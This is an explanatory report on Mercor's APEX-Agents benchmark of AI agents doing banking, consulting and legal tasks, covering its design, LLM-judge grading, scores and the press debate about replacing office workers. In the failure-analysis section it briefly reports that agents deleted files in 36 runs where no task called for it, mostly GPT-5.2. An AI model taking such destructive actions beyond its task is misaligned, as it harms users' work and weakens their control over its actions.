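# APEX-Agents and the debate over AI replacing office workers

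## What was published in January 2026 and what the dispute is about

APEX-Agents tests how well AI systems carry out office tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, published it on 21 January 2026. The accompanying paper, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), reports that the best of the eight systems in the first round, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks. Within days, several news outlets took that figure as evidence that AI was not ready to replace office professionals. The dispute is over whether a test score can support that conclusion and, if so, for how long.

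By mid-November 2026 the top score had risen from 24% to 84.2%, which Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page credits to another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Mercor revised the test in between. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 240 tasks instead of 480 and a stricter grader, and reports that clearer task specifications raised scores overall. The 84.2% may also be a mean score, which gives credit for partly correct work and is the main ranking measure named on Mercor's leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, whereas the 24% counted only tasks that the system got entirely right. Gemini 3 Flash had a mean score of 39.5% in January, so the rise is steep on either measure.

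### Agents, benchmarks, tasks and jobs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as files, spreadsheets and email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often set in ordinary language. A plain chatbot, by contrast, answers from what the user types or pastes in.

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises an APEX-Agents task in which the agent has to work out which employees at a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. The agent gets a file system where information about the employees is mixed with other company papers and the remains of unrelated projects. It has to find the relevant files, read them, compare the employees and write an answer. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and if it relies on the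 wrong file, it fails even when its reasoning is good.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, used to compare AI systems. Professionals wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents and the pass-or-fail criteria for each, and a separate language model grades the answers. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. The January leaderboard used Pass@1, the share of tasks an agent passes in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0% therefore means that, given a random task from the set, it would meet every criterion about one time in four. The score does not show that 24% of a banker's job had been automated, although some of the coverage invited that inference.

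Knowledge work is paid work that people do mainly with information. APEX-Agents covers three highly paid groups of knowledge workers, namely lawyers, bankers and consultants. It does not cover others, such as accountants, librarians and IT staff.

Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between a task and a job. A task is a bounded piece of work with a recognisable result, such as updating a valuation or checking whether a data transfer complies with a privacy law. A job is all the work an employer pays one person to do, which usually includes deciding which tasks need doing, finding out what a client wants and answering for mistakes. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses O*NET, an American catalogue that divides 923 occupations into 18,797 tasks, or about 20 each. The 29 AI benchmarks on the map cover 924 of those tasks, roughly 5%.

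Mercor also asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. Vidgen and colleagues found that the core activities of their professions took up 47% of it, with the rest going to meetings, communications, administration, learning and unproductive time. The tasks in APEX-Agents are drawn from the core activities, so the benchmark gives little direct evidence about the rest. AI could still reduce some of that other work, since agents can write emails and fill in forms, and some meetings would be unnecessary if fewer people shared the work.

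"Replace" is also ambiguous. An agent might take over many of an analyst's tasks while the bank keeps the analyst and expects more from her. Or a bank might find that four analysts with agents can do the work of six, and hire fewer, even though no agent can do any one analyst's whole job. Mercor's announcement used the word for a model that could do a professional's work from start to finish, but an employer could cut staff with a much less capable model.

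### Mercor and its customers

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, high-school debating teammates, founded Mercor in 2023 as a hiring tool, and the company later moved into training data. It recruits specialists such as engineers, lawyers and doctors and pairs them with AI laboratories that need human judgment to train their models. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. A lawyer might judge a model's answers to legal questions, or write a hard problem and the criteria for a good solution, and this kind of material can be used to train models or to test them.

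Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November 2026, double its October 2025 valuation, and the company claimed a network of more than five million experts, according to Riley (2026) in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*. Foody, who was chief executive when the benchmark came out, now shares that post with Hiremath. AI model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document that the news site The Information obtained and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) summarised.

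The company that ranks the models makes its money from the laboratories that build them. Test results that show the best models failing at valuable work also advertise the data that might help them pass.

That is a good reason to examine how Mercor chose the tasks, but not to dismiss the result. Mercor released all 480 original tasks with their criteria and model answers, along with the software for running agents on them, so outsiders could repeat the evaluation. Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, thought the grading method was reasonable. They were less sure about the task selection, because the professionals had made tasks harder after seeing how leading models handled them, and they could not tell how much this had made the tasks differ from ordinary work.

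### From the launch to the headlines

Mercor's announcement of 21 January, *Introducing APEX-Agents* (2026), by Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, presented the benchmark as a test of whether agents could produce work that a manager or client would accept. It stated that "No model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end." The conclusion that the press drew was thus partly Mercor's own, but it left out the qualifier "end-to-end".

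TechCrunch, a technology news site, followed on 22 January with Russell Brandom's article *Are AI agents ready for the workplace?* Brandom compared the result with a prediction that AI would replace knowledge work, which he attributed to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He wrote that nearly two years later most white-collar work was still "relatively unaffected", and that Mercor's findings partly explained why. He also interviewed Foody, and noted that AI developers have a history of overcoming hard benchmarks. TechInformed, a business technology site, covered the scores the next day.

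Foody had told TechCrunch that the models were like an intern who gets things right a quarter of the time, up from 5 or 10% a year earlier. On 25 January, Geo.tv (2026), the website of a Pakistani broadcaster, repeated the comparison to an unreliable intern but presented it as a conclusion of the study and left out the rate of improvement. It reported that AI's "full takeover of office jobs" was not near. In early February, the careers site Built In put the same message in a headline, *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now*.

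### Where the positions lie

The press concluded that agents that fail three out of four professional tasks cannot take over professional jobs. Evidence beyond Mercor's also supported this conclusion as of January 2026. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report found that agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to fully automate many jobs.

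The other side predicts that AI will take over office work. Vidgen and colleagues write that if agents could do professional work reliably, anyone could call up a large team of skilled experts on demand. Nadella's place on this side is doubtful, because nine days before TechCrunch's article, Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, had grouped him with executives who stress the lasting value of emotional intelligence at work.

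Foody accepts the low score but emphasizes the speed of change. In February he told Business Insider that he expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of 2026, and the article's headline attributed to him the view that agents were still on track to replace consultants. He later used softer language in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), writing that every job would need its own agents and that more people would work alongside them. By then Mercor was selling its services to employers as well as to laboratories, which may partly explain the change of tone.

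Brand and Burnham doubt that such scores, high or low, can settle much about jobs. They think even very high scores would not mean that agents could do a whole profession, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. Instead, they expect that professionals would then spend less time executing work and more time delegating and checking it. They also suspect that the clumsy tools Mercor gave the agents held them back, which would mean the low scores understate what the models can do. They do expect progress on the benchmark to come with real usefulness.

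People at Mercor have since made similar points. Hiremath told Riley that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on the systems, policies and odd cases of a particular business. Barton (2026) remarked in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a Mercor study of accountants, that scores had soared while AI seemed to add little or nothing to American productivity growth. Scores also depend heavily on the test. In November 2026 the best result on the law tasks of APEX-Agents was 76.7%, while the leading model scored 27.4% on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys had built.

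### The questions that divide them

The press reading and the prediction of replacement both assume that a model's APEX-Agents score shows how close it is to replacing office workers, an assumption Brand and Burnham reject. TechCrunch argued that a model that could reliably answer the benchmark's legal questions could effectively replace many working lawyers. Given the 84.2% score, anyone who reasons this way and took 24% as good news for office workers must conclude either that many of those jobs are now in danger or that the score was weak evidence about them in January too. Deciding between these conclusions requires knowing how much of the failure in January came from the models themselves and how much from the tools, the wording of the tasks or an all-or-nothing grading rule.

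Foody's argument depends on the upward trend in scores. Some of the rise since January comes from a revision of the test that made its tasks clearer, and only the part that comes from better models supports his argument. It also depends on the improvement carrying over to work outside the benchmark, where nobody has written the criteria in advance.

The dispute is also about whether agents that can do a job's tasks can replace the people who hold the job. If the parts of a job that no benchmark covers amount to a little supervision, near-perfect scores should worry those people. If those parts are most of what clients pay for, the profession could survive even if agents passed every task in the set, though perhaps with fewer juniors.

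Employment records offer a way to test whether AI is replacing office workers without relying on a benchmark. TechCrunch started from the premise that AI had barely affected white-collar work. If AI does replace these workers, the change should eventually appear in hiring, layoffs and pay. But employment records lag behind the technology and also reflect interest rates and ordinary business cycles, so little change in the labour market in early 2026 could mean that agents were not good enough or that employers had not yet reorganised around them.

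## How APEX-Agents works and what its first results were

### From a survey to 33 simulated projects

To build the benchmark, Mercor started with its survey of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, which identified the core activities in each profession. Teams of experienced professionals then acted out projects involving those activities. Foody and colleagues mention a week-long consulting project for an invented European oil and gas company that wanted to cut costs. The participants worked together in Google Workspace, Google's office software, and what they produced became the material for the test. According to Mercor, each project took 5 to 10 days.

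Mercor calls each simulated project a world. Vidgen and colleagues list 33 worlds (10 in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law), with an average of 166 files each. Box, which sells online file storage, advised on how to arrange the files. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, commented on the legal worlds and vouched for the value of the tasks.

The professionals then wrote 160 tasks for each profession, or 14 to 15 per world. In total, 256 people contributed, all from Mercor's marketplace, with a median of 11 years' experience. Each task came with a rubric, a "gold output" (a reference answer), and an estimate of how long a professional would need. The estimates averaged 1.82 hours, from 1.36 hours in banking to 2.40 in law.

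The tasks mainly involve analysing numbers and documents. Of the 160 banking tasks, 42 concern discounted cash flow models, which value a company by the cash it should produce in future, and another 46 concern how a result changes when an assumption changes. Legal research and contract review account for nearly half of the law tasks. Only six law tasks involve drafting a court motion, and only five consulting tasks call for a strategy recommendation. The task writers evidently favoured work with answers that can be checked. That suits a pass-or-fail rubric but leaves out much of the open-ended advice that clients also pay for.

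### Two of the tasks

Mercor's researchers published one banking task in full, chosen because it is short. The agent has to report the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company with the stock symbol KVUE, to two decimal places. This ratio is the price of a share divided by a year's earnings per share. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent must take the price from the discounted cash flow model in the project's files and the earnings from annual accounts with a particular date. It also has to use diluted earnings, which spread the profit over all the shares that would exist if holders of options and similar rights used them.

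The agent only has to divide one number by another, so the hard part is finding the right two numbers among many files. An agent that took the share price from the stock market, or the earnings from an older set of accounts, would get a plausible ratio but fail the task. Single-number tasks like this are common in the banking part, which is why its rubrics average only 2.93 criteria, against 4.57 in law and 4.68 in consulting. They aren't necessarily easy, since some require the agent to change several assumptions in a financial model and update many intermediate values first.

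Quinn's article *Can AI Agents Replace White-Collar Workers?*, on the technology news site DIGIT, quotes a different kind of law task. A client is considering two template contracts for Acme, a steel supplier that imports from outside the North American trade zone and is under financial pressure from new tariffs. The agent has to compare how the templates deal with the cost of the tariffs. The client is also thinking of giving Acme cash, secured on the money that Acme's customers owe it. The client wants to know whether this would expose it to creditors' claims if Acme went bankrupt, and which template would give it more operational control.

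No single figure answers that question, so the task's writer has to break a good legal memo into short statements that are either true or false of the agent's answer. An answer that got the tariffs right and the bankruptcy wrong would be useful to a lawyer who knew which half to trust, but it would fail on the measure Mercor used for its January ranking.

### How the agents worked

An agent gets one instruction and then works alone. Each world comes with applications for mail, chat, calendars, documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and running code, and some worlds add sources of financial data. Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search to keep the results reproducible. Every agent's standing instructions also forbid asking for clarification. A junior lawyer with the Acme question could ask a partner what the client means by operational control, but the agent has to guess or look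 for clues in the files.

The agent works in a loop. At each step it reads the current state of the work, reasons about what to do next and uses one or more tools. The loop ends when the agent submits a final answer. If it reaches 250 steps without submitting one, the run ends and counts as a failure. The researchers found that agents still working at that point were usually repeating themselves without making progress. Long runs can generate more text than a model can handle at once, so whenever the record fills 70% of the available space, the software summarizes it but keeps the ten latest messages unchanged.

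One part of this arrangement probably made extra work for the agents that an office worker would not have. At the start of a run, they cannot directly use the spreadsheets or the mail. They have only a to-do list and commands for finding tools and adding them to a "toolbelt". Over 30,720 runs, the agents added tools about 200,000 times and inspected tools about 78,000 times, which together made up more than a fifth of all their tool calls. This fits Brand and Burnham's suspicion that clumsy tools held the agents back, but it does not show how many failures the tools caused.

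### How a model graded the answers

Each rubric has 1 to 10 criteria, and each criterion covers something an answer must contain to be complete. Style and extra insights earn no marks. The judge model was Gemini 3 Flash, on a setting that limits how long it reasons. For each criterion, it received the prompt, the agent's output and a log of what the agent had changed, but not the steps that led to the answer. It then returned a verdict of "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. Eight agents attempted each of 480 tasks eight times, producing roughly 125,000 verdicts.

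To check the judge, the researchers had experts grade answers against individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. The sample covered 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, with answers from three models for each task. The judge's verdict matched the experts' in 736 of 747 cases, or 98.5%. It passed 7 of the 535 cases that the experts had failed, and failed 4 of the 212 that they had passed.

Small error rates matter more when an agent has to meet every criterion. If the judge wrongly fails 1.9% of the criteria that an agent has met, and these errors are independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria has about a 7% chance of failing. That would lower a score of 24% by a point or two, though wrongly passed answers would offset some of the loss. The judge also graded all 480 gold outputs correctly, which suggests that it is reliable on answers similar to those the rubric's writer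 had in mind, but is weaker evidence that it can grade correct answers in an unexpected form.

A more awkward problem is that Gemini 3 Flash came first in a ranking that it had graded itself. Language models tend to favour text written by themselves or closely related models, which researchers call self-preference bias. Mercor's researchers acknowledged the risk but argued that it was small, because the judge could not see how an agent had reached its answer and because precise criteria leave less room for favouritism than a vague quality such as helpfulness. They also checked 84 verdicts on Gemini 3 Flash's own outputs and found only one wrongful pass, a rate in line with the other agents.

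One error in 84 is weak evidence, because the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, several times the judge's average. The argument from precise criteria is also less convincing than it looked in January. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judge models on pass-or-fail criteria drawn from two benchmarks, one on following instructions and one on writing code. A computer program can verify the results of both. When an output had failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On the coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own work as with that of unrelated models, even though it was the most accurate of the twelve judges. The study did not include Gemini 3 Flash, and two of the three Google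 models it did include showed almost no bias on either benchmark, so it is hard to say how much bias to expect in Mercor's case.

The size of the bias hardly matters for the argument about office jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 23.0% under the same judge, which had no obvious bias towards it. Self-preference might have put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2, but it would have done so by raising Gemini's score, so it cannot explain why the best score was so low. Bennett and colleagues replaced Mercor's judge in September with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outside researchers ran the January tasks for *WorkGenesis* (2026) and averaged the scores of two judge models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Pombal and colleagues found that combining judges reduces the bias but does not remove it.

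### Four ways of counting success

The researchers ran each agent eight times on every task because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They then summarised the runs in four ways. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, and an agent passes task $i$ in $c_i$ of its eight runs. Then

$$\text{Pass@1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{8}$$

is the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds. Pass@8 is the share of tasks with $c_i \geq 1$, which the agent passes at least once. Pass^8 is the share with $c_i = 8$, which it passes every time. The mean score ignores the pass mark and averages the share of criteria that the agent meets.

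For example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks eight times each and passes them 8, 4, 1 and 0 times. Its pass rates are 100%, 50%, 12.5% and 0%, which average to a Pass@1 of 40.6%. It passed three of the four tasks at least once, so its Pass@8 is 75%. It passed only one task on all eight runs, so its Pass^8 is 25%. If the task it never passed has four criteria and the agent met three of them on every run, that task adds nothing to these figures but counts as 75% in the mean score.

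Which number matters depends on how somebody would use the agent. Pass@8 is relevant if a person can recognise the right answer among eight, which is realistic when checking is much quicker than doing the work. Checking the KVUE ratio isn't much quicker, because eight different numbers would all look plausible and the checker would have to go back to the files. Pass^8 is closer to what an employer would want before letting an agent work without supervision. The mean score gives credit for drafts that a person could finish, but it can also give credit for an answer made worthless by one mistake.

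### The January results

The table gives the results that Vidgen and colleagues published for all eight agents. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Mean score | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 24.0% (20.7–27.3) | 39.5% | 36.7% (32.3–41.0) | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23.0% (19.8–26.2) | 38.7% | 40.0% (35.6–44.4) | 11.0% |
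| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 18.4% (15.5–21.3) | 34.8% | 34.0% (29.8–38.3) | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.4% (15.7–21.1) | 34.1% | 37.3% (32.9–41.7) | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 18.3% (15.4–21.3) | 32.9% | 31.0% (26.9–35.4) | 7.7% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 15.2% (12.8–17.7) | 30.3% | 32.9% (28.7–37.3) | 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 4.7% (3.3–6.1) | 14.5% | 11.5% (8.8–14.4) | 1.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.0% (2.9–5.2) | 11.5% | 14.4% (11.5–17.5) | 0.3% |

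The last two are open models, which anyone can download and run, and they did far worse than the six commercial ones.

Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by one percentage point, or about five tasks out of 480. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers randomly drew 480 tasks from the original set 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and rescored the models each time. The intervals for the two models overlapped for most of their length. The researchers also compared the models in pairs with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where two models got different results. Two equally good models should each win about half of those tasks. The test showed that if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 56% of the time, so the two are statistically tied. Both were significantly better than the other six models, even after a correction for the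 number of pairs compared.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because the resampling treated every task as independent. Tasks from the same world share files, and an agent that misunderstands how one project is organised may fail several of that project's tasks together.

Gemini 3 Flash also used far more computing to get its score. It processed about 5.3 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) per run, five times as many as GPT-5.2 and eight times as many as Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2 Thinking took the most steps, averaging 92 per run, but came last.

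The other measures show that Gemini 3 Flash passed about 13% of the tasks in all eight attempts and failed about 63% every time. On the remaining 23% or so, it succeeded in a little under half of its runs. With an independent one-in-four chance on every attempt, it would have passed about 89% of the tasks at least once and almost none every time. The comparison with an intern who is right a quarter of the time therefore hides that the agent could do some tasks dependably. If an employer could tell in advance which tasks those were, an agent with a score of 24% might already be worth using on them. Further attempts would not have helped much with the other tasks, because Pass@8 was no more than one point higher than the figure for seven attempts.

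No profession stood out as safe or exposed. The best scores were 27.3% in banking (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2), 25.9% in law (Gemini 3 Flash), and 22.7% in consulting (GPT-5.2). Individual models varied more across professions. GPT-5 passed 27.3% of the banking tasks but only 12.3% of the consulting tasks, and five of the six commercial models did worst in consulting. Consulting's longer rubrics may explain part of its gap with banking, since they give an agent more chances to fail, but they cannot explain much of its gap with law, where the rubrics are almost as long. With 160 tasks per profession, the leading models' scores also have a margin of error of roughly five or six points.

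### How the agents failed

The researchers sorted every run by its outcome. Most failed runs ended with an answer, which often met none of the criteria.

| Model | Pass | Partly correct | Zero | Out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 32.6% | 40.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 35.1% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 34.9% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
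| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 33.7% | 46.9% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 34.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 26.6% | 62.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 19.1% | 47.1% | 29.8% |

Quinn reported that every agent scored zero in at least 40% of its runs, and gave running out of steps as one of the reasons. The researchers counted the runs that ran out of steps separately, and these were rare except for the two open models. A zero also doesn't always mean that the agent did little of the work. In 92 of the 480 tasks, the rubric has a single criterion, so an agent gets either full marks or zero. If it did nearly all the work on a valuation but used the wrong tax rate, it could score the same as an agent that never opened the file. Another 79 tasks have only two criteria.

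Mercor's *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026), published two days after the launch, describes in detail how the open model GLM 4.6 failed a question about an American company's payments to its shareholders. The company was an S corporation, a type of firm that must pay its owners in proportion to their shares to keep its tax status. The agent found the right records but assumed that the payments matched the shareholdings without checking the sums. It wrote a professional-looking memo that said the company was largely complying with the law, although one shareholder had received too much in two separate years.

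This kind of error is worse for an employer than a run that stops halfway, because nothing in the memo would alert a busy partner to it. It also suggests that the agent struggled less from a lack of legal knowledge than because it didn't test what the documents implied. Foody and colleagues explained the overall results in a similar way, writing that many agents were able to do the tasks but could not manage ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of the whole job. Mercor may have caused some of the ambiguity, however, since Bennett and colleagues later admitted that some tasks could have been more specific.

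The researchers also compared successful and failed runs in the 937 cases where an agent had both passed and failed the same task, so harder tasks could not explain the failures. The successful runs were about six steps shorter and used slightly more kinds of tools, which fits the idea that failing agents often repeat an unproductive action instead of trying something else. Destructive mistakes were rare. No task required deleting files, but agents did so in 36 of the 30,720 runs, and GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those.

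### What a score of 24% can mean

The score is an average over a set of tasks, so its meaning depends on how Mercor chose them. Brand and Burnham noted that the task writers revised tasks to make them harder for leading models. Foody and colleagues wrote that this approach had let them identify cases where current models were unreliable. This is sensible for a company that wants to improve models, because a test that every model passes doesn't show developers what to fix. But it means that 24% can't be taken as an estimate of how much professional work AI could do in January 2026.

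Suppose a lawyer drafts ten tasks from her ordinary week, and an agent can already do six of them. If she makes those six harder until the agent fails most of them, it might score 20% on the finished set, even though it could do 60% of her drafts. The APEX-Agents tasks were probably harder for the models of the time than a random sample of similar work, but nobody outside Mercor can say how large this effect was, because the published set doesn't include the drafts.

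The process may also have aimed the tasks at the weaknesses of the models the writers used. A later model with different weaknesses would then score somewhat higher without being better at the work in general.

Other features of the test made it easier than office work. The prompt states what output the agent must produce. That output is a message in 422 of the 480 tasks (88%), and the other 58 require the agent to create or edit a file. Most of those files are documents and spreadsheets. Only six are presentations, although consultants told Mercor that preparing and giving presentations is one of the main things they do. The agents did worse when they had to produce a file, with drops of 4.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A set of tasks with a more realistic share of slides and spreadsheets would probably have given lower scores.

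The average also doesn't weight tasks by how often they come up or what they are worth. The set has equal numbers of tasks from each profession, and a quick lookup counts as much as an afternoon's contract review. Even if the tasks had been of ordinary difficulty, the score could not be read as a share of anyone's working hours.

The researchers checked that people could do the tasks. Experts who had not helped write or review them worked through 96, a fifth of the set, from scratch. The researchers found a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or accompanying data in 10% of these, and applied the corrections to the rest of the set. They published no pass rate for the experts, so there is no human score to compare with the 24%. A fault in the data, such as a wrong label, would not affect an agent's result, but a wrong criterion could make a task impossible to pass. Wrong criteria may have lowered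 the scores slightly, but they could not account for most of the failures.

In the same check, the experts needed an average of 1.37 hours for the 96 tasks. The writers had estimated 1.70 hours, which was 24% too high. If they overestimated by the same proportion on the other tasks, the average for the whole set is about an hour and a half, compared with their estimate of 1.82 hours. The tasks are substantial by the standards of earlier AI tests, but they are still small parts of a banking deal or a lawsuit.

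### Mercor's interest in a low score

Mercor quickly connected the low scores with the data it sells. In the same article as the S corporation example, Foody and colleagues reported that training on Mercor's data could raise scores on the new benchmark. Applied Compute, which specialises in training models, had trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks that Mercor's experts wrote. Neither these tasks nor the 50 worlds they came from appeared in APEX-Agents. The model's Pass@1 nearly doubled from 3.8%, and its score on the law tasks tripled. On the question about shareholder payments, the trained model read the relevant parts of the tax code, wrote short programs to check the sums and found the overpayments. Foody and colleagues concluded that more data would probably bring further gains.

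That is a sales argument, with the benchmark as its measure of success. The experiment still seems informative. Doubling a score of 3.8% leaves the model below 8%, far behind the commercial models, but the gains carried over to new worlds, which suggests that it had learned habits of work rather than particular answers. It may also have learned what Mercor's experts like to see in an answer, since experts from the company wrote both sets of tasks.

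Mercor now sells such data under the benchmark's name. Its *Off-the-shelf data* lists 2,620 "APEX Agents" tasks that AI developers can license for training, including 830 in finance, 590 in consulting and 530 in law. The likely buyers include the companies whose models were tested. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* lists "the top 5 AI labs" among the company's users. The press has named three customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which made six of the eight models in the January table.

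The tasks were, however, released openly. Vidgen and colleagues chose a licence that lets others reuse them as long as nobody trains a model on them, and anyone who wants the files has to share contact details first. Mercor's activity feed on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the dataset, shows that 58 gold outputs were later added as files, which suggests that the original release lacked them. On its leaderboard page, Mercor describes the entire dataset as open in one place but states in another that the full set of tasks stays private so that models cannot train on it.

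Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, used the release to make its own version of the test, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which leaves out two of the ten banking worlds and keeps 452 tasks. According to *WorkGenesis*, the two were left out because they rely on outside financial data that changes in real time, so an answer that was correct when the expert wrote it may no longer match what the agent finds. A company that published only its scores could have kept this kind of flaw hidden.

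Because the benchmark is open, anyone can rerun the agents, use a different judge model or dispute a criterion, so it would have been risky for Mercor to grade the models unfairly. The choice of tasks is harder to check. Outsiders can read all 480 tasks and judge whether they resemble real work, but they cannot see which drafts the writers made harder or dropped because an agent had already done them well. Mercor has an interest in finding gaps that its data could fill, and that interest could have influenced the result most while the tasks were being written and selected.

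## The case that AI was not ready to replace office professionals

Most journalists who covered APEX-Agents in January and February 2026 treated its tasks as representative of office work. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch thought the results helped explain why white-collar work had changed so little even though AI models had improved so much. If the models mostly failed when they had to work the way lawyers and bankers do, employers still needed people in those jobs.

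Pieced together from several articles, the argument runs as follows:

1. The tasks resemble work that bankers, consultants and lawyers do for clients.
2. Such work has to be entirely right. A client can't rely on a valuation with the wrong share count or a contract review that misses a clause.
3. The best agent failed three times in four, and even with eight attempts at each task, no agent passed more than 40% of them.
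4. So an employer could not leave an agent to do the work alone.

In Mercor's announcement, Foody and colleagues wrote that no model was ready to replace a professional "end-to-end". Urwin (2026), in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents — for Now*, wrote that none of the agents had consistently shown the reliability or judgment to work without supervision. Geo.tv concluded that a full takeover of office jobs was not near, and Quinn wrote that agents were "nowhere close to replacing human expertise".

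### How realistic the tasks were

Professionals wrote the tasks for a test, not for a client, although Geo.tv described them as genuine queries from lawyers, consultants and bankers. Vidgen and colleagues based 22 of the 33 projects on entirely invented companies, 9 on real companies in invented situations, and 2 on a mix of real and invented companies. In each project, one expert played the customer and the others took roles such as partner or associate. The invented details probably matter little, since valuing a made-up company takes the same steps as valuing a real one.

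More importantly, the writers made tasks harder after seeing how AI handled them. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all later scored about 18%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the writers did not use for testing, scored 24% and 23%. Those two may simply be better agents, and Grok 4, which the writers also did not use, scored lower than the three test models. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the writers had targeted the test models' weaknesses. The failure rate of "three times in four" reported in the press is therefore best read as a rate for hard tasks.

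### How often professionals get such work right

The argument also relies on a standard that the press did not check against human performance. Without a pass rate for the experts who tried the tasks, readers can't tell whether a typical lawyer or banker would have scored 95% or 60%.

The closest evidence comes from accounting. Barton hired 12 licensed junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from another Mercor benchmark. Their accuracy averaged about 37% and ranged from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. GPT-5, which passed only 18.3% of the APEX-Agents tasks, scored about 69% on the accounting tasks.

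Twelve juniors doing well-defined work in a different profession can't represent experienced lawyers and bankers, and people may take less care in a study than they would with a client waiting. But the result makes it hard to assume that a professional working alone would get nearly everything right. Firms don't assume it either, so a partner reviews an associate's memo before it goes to the client. Work has to be entirely right when it leaves the firm, and review is one way firms meet that requirement.

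The press was right that a score of 24% was far too low for work that nobody would check. The score is weaker evidence that agents were much worse than the people they might replace, because those people never took the same test.

### What the failures looked like

Brandom wrote that most of the time the models came back with a wrong answer or none. That description is fair under the benchmark's all-or-nothing rule, but it understates the value of many failed runs. About a third of the leading models' runs met some of the criteria but not all. Among the failed runs of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, about 43% met some of the criteria.

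Gemini 3 Flash's partly right runs met a little under half of their criteria on average. Runs that passed contributed 24.0 points of its 39.5% mean score, so the other 15.5 points came from the 32.6% of runs that were partly right. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost the same. A memo with half of the essential points would not be good enough to send to a client, though a colleague might find it useful as a first draft.

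Quinn mentioned the runs that scored zero but not those that earned partial credit. He also wrote that the agents had "consistently failed" tasks that needed deep reasoning and judgment, and Gemini 3 Flash did fail about 63% of tasks on all eight attempts. But about the rest, Vidgen and colleagues wrote that agents were "capable of executing complex professional services work, but often do so inconsistently". An employer who can't predict when an agent will fail has good reason to supervise it, but "nowhere close" poorly describes a system that sometimes does the work correctly.

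The 40% figure for results after several attempts doesn't show how well an agent would do with a manager's corrections. A manager who sends work back usually explains what is wrong with it, but the agents got no feedback between attempts, started from scratch each time, and were not allowed to ask questions. The figure does fit the argument's conclusion, which is about agents working alone.

### The explanation from scattered information

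According to TechInformed, Foody told TechCrunch that the agents' biggest problem was "tracking down information across multiple domains", an explanation for their failures that several outlets repeated. Office workers don't get everything they need in one place. Some of it may be in a Slack chat, some in a Google Drive spreadsheet and some in a client's email. Geo.tv added that people move between these sources fairly easily, while AI systems struggle when the information is scattered and ambiguous.

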